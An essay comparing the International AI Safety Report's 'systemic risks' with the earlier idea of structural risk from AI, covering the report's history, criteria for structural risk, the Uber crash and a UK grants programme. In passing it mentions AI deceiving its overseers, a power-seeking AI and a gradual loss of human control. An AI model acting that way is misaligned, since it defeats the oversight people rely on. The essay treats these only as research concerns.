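# Systemic Risks in the International AI Safety Report and the Earlier Idea of Structural Risk from AI

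## The report and the two three-way divisions of AI risk

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and about 30 countries back it. Since its interim edition of May 2024, the report has divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

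Five years before the report, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) also divided AI risk into three parts in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Their division, called the risk triad here, consists of accidents, misuse and structure. Structure means the incentives and circumstances that AI changes and that in turn affect how people build and use it. Misuse means nearly the same as the report's malicious use, and accidents nearly the same as its malfunctions, but it is unclear whether structure means the same as systemic risk. The question has some practical importance because governments commissioned the report to inform their policy, while the risk triad comes from an article on the website Lawfare.

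### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments at the summit agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the British term for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the mandate. Britain commissioned Bengio as chair, with a group of academics to help him and a panel of country representatives to advise him. They were to summarise existing research within a "narrowly defined scope", produce no new material and make no policy recommendations. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, supported the plan, as did the European Union.

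Independent researchers write the report. For the January 2025 edition, Daniel Privitera, the lead writer, and Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, led a writing group of nearly thirty people, mostly from universities and research institutes. The senior advisers included people with very different views of the dangers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. Civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also reviewed the text. Staff at Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, ran most of the secretariat.

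Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member for that edition. The panel comments on the content, but the UK government's rules for the project give the chair the final decision. A government does not endorse the report's findings by nominating a member, and every edition carries a disclaimer saying so.

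The original plan was for two instalments in 2024. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, came out before the Seoul summit in May, with 75 contributing experts. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, came out a few weeks late, in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It had 96 experts, including the panel and the advisers, and only about a third of them were in the writing group.

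According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report, so the report's team added shorter Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on 15 October 2025. It covers new capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second, also by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), came out on 25 November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

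Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with over 100 experts. It kept the same three categories but narrowed its scope to "emerging risks". Its list of nominating countries does not include the United States, which had a member on the panel for both the interim and the January 2025 editions. The list has 29 nations, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the same figure.

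### What the writers cover and what they leave out

The report covers only general-purpose AI. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his co-writers count a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system, meaning a finished product such as the ChatGPT app, counts if it is based on a general-purpose model. A model that handles only text can qualify if its tasks are varied enough, and AlphaFold 3 qualifies even though all its tasks are in structural biology. A general-purpose model still qualifies after a company tunes it for one narrower job. The term sets a much lower bar than "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a possible future AI that equals or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The report focuses on general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of their day, such as GPT-4o and Gemini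 1.5 Pro at the end of 2024.

The International AI Safety Report excludes from its scope narrow AI, which developers train for one specific task. It still uses evidence from narrow AI and acknowledges that these systems can cause serious harm, from biased hiring to car crashes. The report leaves military uses of narrow AI, including autonomous weapons, to other forums.

This exclusion makes it awkward to compare the report with the risk triad. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the clearest worries about AI's structural effects were in nuclear deterrence, where better tracking of missiles and submarines might push a frightened state to escalate first. Narrow military AI would presumably do much of that tracking. The report doesn't include nuclear instability among its systemic risks, so a reader cannot tell whether its writers doubted the mechanism or just considered it outside their remit.

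The ban on policy recommendations has a similar but milder effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ended by calling for social scientists and historians to be brought into AI policy, and for work to start on shared norms and institutions, because one company or country acting alone cannot remove a structural risk. The International AI Safety Report could describe such a risk as fully as its writers liked, but it could not recommend how to address it.

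The International AI Safety Report states that it does not aim to assess every societal impact of AI, including its benefits, so a harm missing from its list may still be one its writers take seriously.

### The two divisions side by side

The three categories first appeared in the interim edition of May 2024, and the January 2025 edition kept them with minor wording changes. The right-hand column gives the January 2025 version.

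| | Risk triad (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) | International AI Safety Report (since May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to do harm | **Misuse**, e.g. deepfakes for political disruption, drones as mobile explosives | **Malicious use**: fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks |
| AI behaves in ways nobody intended | **Accidents**, e.g. a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes | **Malfunctions**: reliability issues, bias, loss of control |
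| The third category | **Structure**, e.g. AI makes nuclear forces look insecure, and a state that only wants to defend itself escalates | **Systemic risks**: labour markets, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, copyright |

The top two rows match closely, with small differences. For instance, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse category covers any unethical use, with malice as only the clearest case. In the bottom row, the columns contain different kinds of thing. The left column describes a mechanism in which a reasonable person, under pressure that AI has created, makes a dangerous choice. The right column lists areas of life in which wide deployment of AI might do damage beyond what any individual model can do.

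Alongside its three categories, the interim edition lists "cross-cutting risk factors", which the table leaves out. These are conditions that make several risks more likely or more severe, such as the pressure on developers to release products quickly.

### The turn to frontier models

In the five years between the two divisions, the third category nearly dropped out of official discussion, where it had never been well established. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article because people routinely split AI risk into misuse and accidents, and the later essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, makes the same complaint. But policy in 2019 was at least broad enough that it could include the third category. Governments had adopted nearly 20 national plans for AI as a whole, and Canada and France had just launched a panel to study AI's global impacts,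 modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Between 2021 and 2023 attention moved from AI as a whole to the individual model. A few companies were training very large models, at a cost of tens of millions of pounds for the most capable, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. A model is convenient to regulate because it has a developer and a release date, and testers can examine it before release. But they can find only what the model itself does, such as whether it helps a novice with a pathogen or deceives the people who oversee it. No test of a single model will reveal whether its release pushes a rival to skimp on safety, or what happens to wages once every employer has it. Structural risk probably lost ground mainly because, unlike misuse and loss of control, it did not fit the testing and regulation of individual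 models.

By the time of the summit, the UK government had explicitly chosen to focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. In *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction for participants from October 2023, officials wrote that they did not mean to play down wider societal risks such as misinformation, bias and mass automation, but thought existing international and domestic processes could deal with those better. According to the UK government, countries and companies agreed on 2 November on a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment. The government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union, and ten firms and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which supported the "State of the Science" report, is not listed. All these documents date from the autumn of 2023, so they are much better evidence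 of when the shift ended than of when it began.

A British paper from the same October is messier and more revealing. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, groups risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It has no heading for structure, yet structural reasoning turns up in several places:

- Among its own "cross-cutting risk factors" are weak incentives for developers to invest in safety, a possible "race to the bottom" between them, and the concentration of market power. The paper's comparison is with climate change, where a polluter does not bear the full cost of the damage.
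- Under societal harms comes disruption of the labour market, together with bias and the decay of the information environment.
- Under loss of control, besides the scenario of an AI that seeks power, there is a quieter one. People hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper or because competitors do it, until taking control back costs too much, and no developer need have intended any of it.

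The last of these is an almost purely structural risk, yet it is in a category that most readers would associate with rogue machines. The idea of structural risk therefore remained in use when attention turned to frontier models, but without its own name or category.

Seven months later, Bengio's report rearranged the same material. It moved labour markets and market concentration into a new category of systemic risks, which changed market concentration from a risk factor to a risk. It classified bias and loss of control as malfunctions and kept developers' incentives among the cross-cutting factors. It also added the environment, privacy and copyright to the systemic risks, though none of them had its own heading in the discussion paper's account of risks.

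The two documents are closely connected. Bengio sat on the expert panel that reviewed the discussion paper, and the introduction to the interim edition opens with the same sentence as the paper. The links to the risk triad are weaker. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe directed in 2019, commented on the interim edition. Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked for his input, joined the writing group for the January 2025 edition, but the three categories were already in place by then.

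The third category is a little odd, because the summit's hosts had set wider societal risks aside and the mandate called for a narrow scope. The foreword to the interim edition offers a clue: Bengio thanks the Expert Advisory Panel for comments that initially shaped the report's scope. Nominees from Kenya, Indonesia or Brazil had good reason to care about jobs and about who gets to build AI, and they may have asked for more than misuse and loss of control. This is a guess, because the foreword does not specify what they asked for.

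The writers called the new category "systemic". The discussion paper had used the phrase "systemic risks" only in passing, for the dangers that industries like electricity can create. Did the writers mean the same thing by "systemic" as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had meant by "structural"?

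## Structural risk: harm that comes from incentives and circumstances

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a "structural perspective" on risk but did not define structural risk in a sentence, and the phrase "structural risks" appears only near the end of their article. Later writers have had to infer what counts as a structural risk from the argument and its examples, and they have not agreed.

### The last step in a causal chain

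Zwetsloot and Dafoe begin their article by arguing that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system failing. Governments then focus on the same step when they write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish offenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer and that governments could step in at more places along it.

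Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example is the start of the First World War. On one prominent account, European armies depended on railways with interlocking schedules, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to decide fast and call up everyone or no one. A government that feared attack could not safely wait. Many scholars think the war came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty of this kind. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration of their idea than as evidence for it.

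They suggested questions for finding such effects in any technology. Does it make defence look like attack? Can dangerous capabilities spread easily? Does it add to uncertainty, or create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? Does it make a competition look as if the winner will take everything? A "yes" means that people may face a new pressure, which may or may not lead to harm.

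"Structure" is a social science term, usually contrasted with "agency", meaning what individuals decide to do. Someone worried about misuse would try to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology out of that person's hands. Someone worried about accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that better conduct by one agent would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed instead that in many situations a change in one agent's behavior would barely affect the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds a practical reason to focus on the slope: many hikers could start the avalanche, and stopping every one of them is probably very hard.

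### How AI changes the choices people face

Zwetsloot and Dafoe first asked whether AI could push even competent, well-meaning decision-makers towards harmful or risky choices. Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let a state hit back. States protect these weapons by hardening and hiding them (Kilian, 2024, *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*).

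AI could undo some of that protection by helping a state collect and process enough data to track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be secure. A rival would then have reason to fear losing its weapons before it could use them, and might escalate first in a crisis even if it only wanted to defend itself. Kilian adds that a suspected ability to destroy an arsenal could upset the balance just as a real one could. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

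Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. They explained how AI could make a state's deterrent insecure but gave no case in which it had already done so.

Cyber operations may work in a similar way. States already feel pressure to break into each other's networks in advance, a problem scholars call the "cybersecurity dilemma". If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, that pressure grows, and a crisis could escalate faster.

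The article then leaves security for a single sentence on social and economic harms, which it credits to other researchers. It gives each harm a mechanism:

- Markets could become monopolistic if AI leads to increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies.
- Workers could lose their jobs if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour.
- Privacy could erode if AI makes it easier to collect, distribute and make money from data.

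All three subjects are also on the International AI Safety Report's list of systemic risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe regarded them as structural because in each case AI changes what is profitable for companies, not just because they affect society as a whole. The companies that respond may be neither malicious nor careless, though the article acknowledges that some of these outcomes, such as the loss of privacy, could also result from malice.

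### How existing pressures shape AI

Existing political, social and economic structures can also cause harm through AI, including harm that looks at first like a plain accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

Commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving cars. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

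That was a fair reading of what the public knew in February 2019, though some of it had better support than the rest. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had released preliminary findings in May 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that its automatic braking was disabled, but the NTSB had not yet established a probable cause. Uber said it had disabled the braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Insurance Journal, *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash*, 2018). The story about the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, came from Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. The employees alleged that senior leaders were preoccupied with giving him a smooth demonstration ride, despite many warnings about the car's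 safety. Business Insider wrote only that this "may have been" part of the motive.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the article and complicates the example. The system did detect Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification kept changing between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road.

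The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to guard against false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had also deactivated the emergency brake that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed.

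The commentators who blamed the vision system were therefore partly right. The NTSB said the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It traced several contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and faulted Arizona's weak oversight of testing, but it did not mention competitors or careers in its findings.

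Still, much of the NTSB's evidence supports looking beyond the last step. The operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention, but the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of relying on automation. Another operator might well have become distracted too. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked what they were doing. The NTSB's chair, Robert Sumwalt, calls the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a very similar argument.

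But Sumwalt was describing a chain inside one organisation, and that organisation could change it. After the crash, Uber restored Volvo's emergency brake, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake to reduce the force of a crash. The NTSB found that restoring Volvo's brake reduced the risk of testing, and that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the failures of oversight.

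An organisation can thus be a structure that shapes what its members do, while also being an agent in its dealings with everyone else. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers may drift towards failure through organisational dynamics, without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety process. An employee who objects may have little effect on this drift, but the company's leaders could have a large one.

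Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example, autonomous weapons, is stronger. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that such weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A government in that position cannot remove the danger by being careful, because its rivals may go ahead anyway. Legislatures, agencies and courts can bind every company within a country, but no comparable authority stands above states, so states would have to bind one another.

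### Four criteria

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not draw up a checklist, but their argument yields four criteria for deciding whether a risk is structural:

1. The harm could happen even if nobody misused AI and every AI system worked as intended.
2. AI contributes to the harm by changing people's incentives or the circumstances in which they choose.
3. Changing the conduct of one person or organisation would leave most of the risk in place. This is the one-agent test.
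4. Reducing the risk takes collective action, such as a law, a treaty or a norm that binds everyone involved.

The one-agent test is the most distinctive of the four and is easy to misapply. It concerns the level of risk rather than a particular event. One cautious government might have prevented war in 1914, but the timetables would still have raised the risk of war in the next crisis.

The test also depends on who counts as an agent. If a legislature counts, almost no domestic risk is structural, because one organisation could pass a law against it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated regulation as a way of changing the structure, so the test has to apply to those who build, buy or use AI, not to those who regulate them.

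The test is also not enough by itself. If thousands of criminals use AI to run telephone scams, arresting one would leave nearly all the risk in place, but this is still ordinary misuse, and the first criterion rules it out. The fourth criterion adds less than the other three, because a risk that no single agent can remove will usually need a collective remedy. It is useful mainly as a check. If one company could fix the problem by changing its product, the risk probably isn't structural.

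The security and transport examples do very differently against these criteria:

| Example | Possible without misuse or malfunction? | Does the technology change incentives or circumstances? | Does most of the risk survive a change by one agent? | Is the remedy collective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways in 1914 | Yes | Yes, it forces early, all-or-nothing decisions | Probably | Yes |
| Insecure second-strike forces | Yes | Yes, it rewards escalating first | Probably, since a rival may not believe one state's promise of restraint | Yes, through arms control |
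| Autonomous weapons | Partly, since much of the feared harm is accidental | Yes, slower forces fall behind | Yes | Yes |
| The Uber crash | No, the software misread a pedestrian | Hardly, the pressure came from the market and the boss | For one operator, yes; for Uber, no | Partly, through rules for testing |

The nuclear example meets all four criteria, at least if the mechanism is real, while the Uber crash clearly meets none. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made no mistake here, since they used the crash to show that an accident can have structural causes. That is different from claiming that a risk is itself structural, and much of the later argument about the term comes from confusing the two claims.

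### A kind of risk, or a way of looking at any risk?

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* holds that structure is mainly a perspective, not a fixed list of risks. One can ask how incentives contribute to an accident or a case of misuse. Since the same question applies to any part of the existential risk from AI, it makes no sense to ask what share of that risk is structural. A better question is how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it.

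*Clarifications* nevertheless describes two groups of risks, which match the two directions in the 2019 article. The first, "AI risks with structural causes," includes the Uber crash and language models that spread because researchers have reasons to publish and that other people then use for misinformation. The second, "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI," includes nuclear instability and monopolistic markets.

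Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, but each also includes risks that require neither. One such risk is the gradual handover of control to AI under competitive pressure, which the 2023 British discussion paper also described. According to a footnote, structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but this category would have vague boundaries.

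Sam Clarke, who wrote the post with Jess Whittlestone, later said in reply to a comment that the concept now seemed mostly to add "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of these. One could call a risk structural if it is mostly about incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

This is a good objection to any precise sorting of risks, but a weaker one if a rough answer will do. The one-agent test makes "mostly" somewhat clearer by tying it to how much of the risk would remain if one agent behaved better. Nobody can put a reliable number on that for nuclear war, but Uber could fairly clearly do more about its own test cars than one state can do about an arms race.

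Other writers still used the term as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites the 2019 article for structural risks. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses the term both as a category and as a perspective within a few lines. It calls its subject "a current structural risk" and then describes the purpose of taking a "structural risk perspective".

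The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made the strongest defence of the category in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where he argued that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thought the two standard labels misdescribed how a catastrophe would happen. "Misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He also rejected "accident", which suggests unforeseeable bad luck, because he expected people to see the danger and accept some of it in return for a large personal benefit.

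The law has terms for some of the cases between full intent and pure accident. A commenter on *Clarifications* listed oblique intent, where someone knows about the side effect, followed by recklessness and negligence.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" often implies more blame than "structural" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a disaster structural sounds as though no person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point and saw a rhetorical case against the structural framing, but he still thought that framing often described reality better. He worried that if such harms were called accidents, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would miss the incentives that push them to be less careful.

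Shah was right about how the word sounds, but blame and influence are separate matters. A company that gives in to competitive pressure may deserve blame even if its restraint would have changed very little. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin defines structural risks as those that come from an accumulation of events for which no individual actor or action can be blamed. The post's example is petroleum, whose effects include rising seas, aggressive oil states and urban air pollution. It's a good example of harm that accumulates, but unlike the one-agent test, the definition would exclude any case in which someone behaved badly, however little difference their good behaviour would have made.

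Another exchange under Krueger's post shows why people wanted a further category. Steven Byrnes described two countries at war, each of which asks a very advanced AI to help it win. Between them, the two systems kill everyone. By his definitions this is not an accident, because each AI did what its designers wanted, and he did not think either side was necessarily a bad actor. He agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover all the possibilities, but they disagreed about how large the remaining category was. Byrnes thought such cases were marginal and that most of the danger came from AI doing things its designers never wanted.

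Two years later Shah defined the term himself, with Irpan and other colleagues, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper, which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where better conduct by one person, or better alignment or safety controls in one system, would not have prevented the harm. This definition states the one-agent test more strictly than the 2019 article does and extends it to AI systems.

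Shah and colleagues say their four areas are "not a categorization" because they overlap and leave things out. They grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs. This is a sensible compromise between a category and a perspective, but it leads the plan to leave structural risks out of scope, because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply.

A later passage in the same document cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe but uses the term more broadly. It adds that nobody intends the harm and that its cause develops slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract it. The examples include artificial companions that distract people from real relationships, the loss of a sense of achievement at work, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Incentives may play a part in some of these, but the passage doesn't explain how. The term's meaning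 has shifted some way from pressure on decision-makers towards slow harms in general, even though one of the original authors was involved in the document.

Kilian made the most ambitious attempt at a classification. The paper first appeared in June 2024, and the version revised in May 2025 sorts structural risks into three classes:

- Antecedent structural causes come before the AI. For example, competition leads a company to release a model that it has not tested properly.
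- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology, as when social media algorithms drive political polarisation.
- Deleterious feedback loops run both ways. China's merging of civilian and military research increases American distrust, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and China speeds up its own chip-making.

The first two classes are close to the two directions of 2019. Kilian adds a third because feedback loops can turn a manageable problem into an escalating one. But Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which makes it hard to say what belongs only in the third class. Kilian admits that the scheme has "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The second class also includes the use of AI to design a bioweapon, which is misuse by any definition. Nearly every risk would count as structural if the only requirement were that something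 about society or technology comes before the harm.

Kilian comes close to accepting this, writing that structural risks are hard to separate and that it may be clearer to treat structure as a perspective. The paper's proposed index fits that view, because it would track forces such as how fast AI spreads and how much people depend on it, without measuring any specific risk.

The choice affects what goes on a list of risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats races as "risk amplifiers" that make other risks worse.

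Neither side of the dispute is wrong, because the two directions in the 2019 article need different treatment. When existing pressures shape AI, the harm is usually an accident or misuse, and structure is best understood as a way of explaining it. When AI changes the incentives, as in the nuclear example, the harm may involve neither, and then it needs its own category, even one with unclear boundaries. A list of harms from the wide deployment of AI, such as the one in the International AI Safety Report, is mainly comparable to this second kind.

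Even specialists had not settled on a term. In a comment on Krueger's post, Scott Emmons asked where the word "structural" had come from, since the related literature he had seen used "systemic".

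## Four meanings of systemic risk

Emmons was right that people who write about AI often say "systemic", but they mean different things by it. In finance, the word refers to crises that bring down a whole financial system. The International AI Safety Report uses it for harms to society that go beyond any one model. This is nearly the opposite of its meaning in European Union law, where it refers to dangers that come from the most capable models. Some researchers apply it to almost any large-scale harm from AI.

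### Failures that spread and failures that coincide

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that connected failures could cause a whole financial system to collapse. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) explains this meaning before setting it aside. Failures can be connected in two ways. One bank's failure can cause another's because the first bank can no longer pay what it owes, or something that all the banks depend on can break, causing them to fail together.

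Suppose ten banks each rely on an AI model to approve payments, and each model has a 1% chance per year of failing so badly that it ruins any bank using it. If every bank has its own model and the models fail independently, the expected number of bank failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If all ten banks use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail, so the expected number is still 0.1 a year, and the average alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

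But with separate models, the chance that all ten banks fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. With the shared model, it is 1%, or once a century on average.

The shared model even looks safer in most years, because the chance that at least one bank fails is only 1%, compared with 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, with separate models. The average number of failures is the same either way, but with the shared model all ten banks fail in the same year. Ten failures at once usually do far more than ten times the damage of one, because customers of a single failed bank can move to the other nine, but have nowhere to go if all ten fail. If the damage grew with the square of the number of failed banks, for instance, the expected damage would be about nine times as high with the shared model (1 against 0.109).

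Failures that spread from bank to bank behave differently. The last column of this table assumes that the banks have separate models again, but that any bank's failure makes all the others fail.

| | Separate models | One shared model | Separate models, but any failure spreads to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bank failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 9.6% | 1% | 9.6% |
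| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 9.6% |

Real banks would fall somewhere in between. Two banks with different models may still use the same cloud provider, or their suppliers may have started from the same base model. Even if only a tenth of each bank's 1% risk of failure comes from a part they all share, all ten will fail together about once in 1,000 years, 10¹⁷ times as often as with fully separate models.

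This arithmetic does not depend on anyone's incentives. The numbers would be the same whether the banks shared a model because it was cheap, because it was the best one or because a regulator told them to.

### A definition from a grants programme

In a note at the start of its section on systemic risks, the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defines them as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". This wording comes from *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, a 2024 web page on which the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, invited researchers to apply for grants. The institute also ran most of the report's secretariat.

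The AI Safety Institute needed the definition to explain how the grants differed from the rest of its work, which had mostly concerned models. *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, its May 2024 announcement, described the institute's focus so far as how models "could be misused or cause inadvertent harm". It then argued that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which the models operate. This sounds a lot like the 2019 argument, except that the institute did not mention incentives at this point.

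The institute's guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), uses misinformation to explain what "systemic" meant. A project to fine-tune a model to get more facts right was ineligible for a grant because it focused on the model. A project that addressed the same harm by helping people trust legitimate content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was eligible.

For the AI Security Institute, "systemic" mainly described a way of tackling a risk, much as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treated structure as a way of looking at one. The International AI Safety Report made it a category of risks and changed what the term covered. The report classifies the manipulation of public opinion as malicious use, although misinformation was the institute's example of a problem with a systemic side. It also classifies cyber offence as malicious use, whereas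 the institute counted work on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks as systemic safety.

The report's list of systemic risks appeared before the definition, which suggests that the list was not derived from it. The contents page of Bengio's interim edition already had the same six risks in May 2024. The government announced the grants that month at the Seoul summit, and the web page with the definition appeared later that year. The report seems to have adopted a definition to fit its existing list, which may be why the definition fits so loosely. Almost any harm to society from widely used AI would qualify, whether or not AI had changed anyone's incentives.

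The guidance for applicants was just as broad. Some of its ideas were close to the finance meaning, such as "large-scale coordinated failures" in financial services, transport systems that all fail at the same time, and organisations that depend on an AI system and are unprepared when it suddenly becomes unavailable. It also suggested stress tests like those financial regulators use. Other ideas were more structural, such as studying how market structure affects systemic risk and whether insurers could price AI risks in a way that rewards safer conduct, but applicants were not required to work on incentives.

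#### What the programme paid for

The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced the programme on 22 May 2024. According to *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Shahar Avin, who joined the institute on secondment, and Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, were to lead it. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects, and the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* promised more phases.

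More than 300 applications came in. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, a panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, each with up to £200,000, as the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes. The projects are a mixed lot:

- Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them.
- The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries with a partner.
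- A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland is looking for ways to stop AI from working out where someone took a photograph.
- Researchers at Edinburgh are studying how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games.
- Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford are working on how an AI system should handle hard choices, which is not far from ordinary model safety.

Both the projects and the International AI Safety Report's list cover work and privacy. But judging by the titles and the institute's summary, no project deals with the environment, copyright or the global divide in AI research, which make up half of that list. None seems to be about races between AI developers either.

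The UK government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change. This was true at first for the systemic grants, since the institute announced the 20 awards under its new name.

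The programme seems not to have gone beyond its first phase. By September 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI safety and security through grant funding and collaborations* listed it as closed to applications, with the 20 projects under way, and did not mention a second phase. The same page advertised the Challenge Fund, which had opened in March 2025 and offered grants of up to the same size for research on AI security. The fund's description warns of "systemic disruptions" if AI fails or people misuse it in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. This meaning of "systemic" is much closer to the one that applies to the ten banks than to the one that covers copyright or the global divide.

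### In EU law, systemic risk belongs to a model

The note in the January 2025 edition also warns that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risks" differently, but does not convey how large the difference is.

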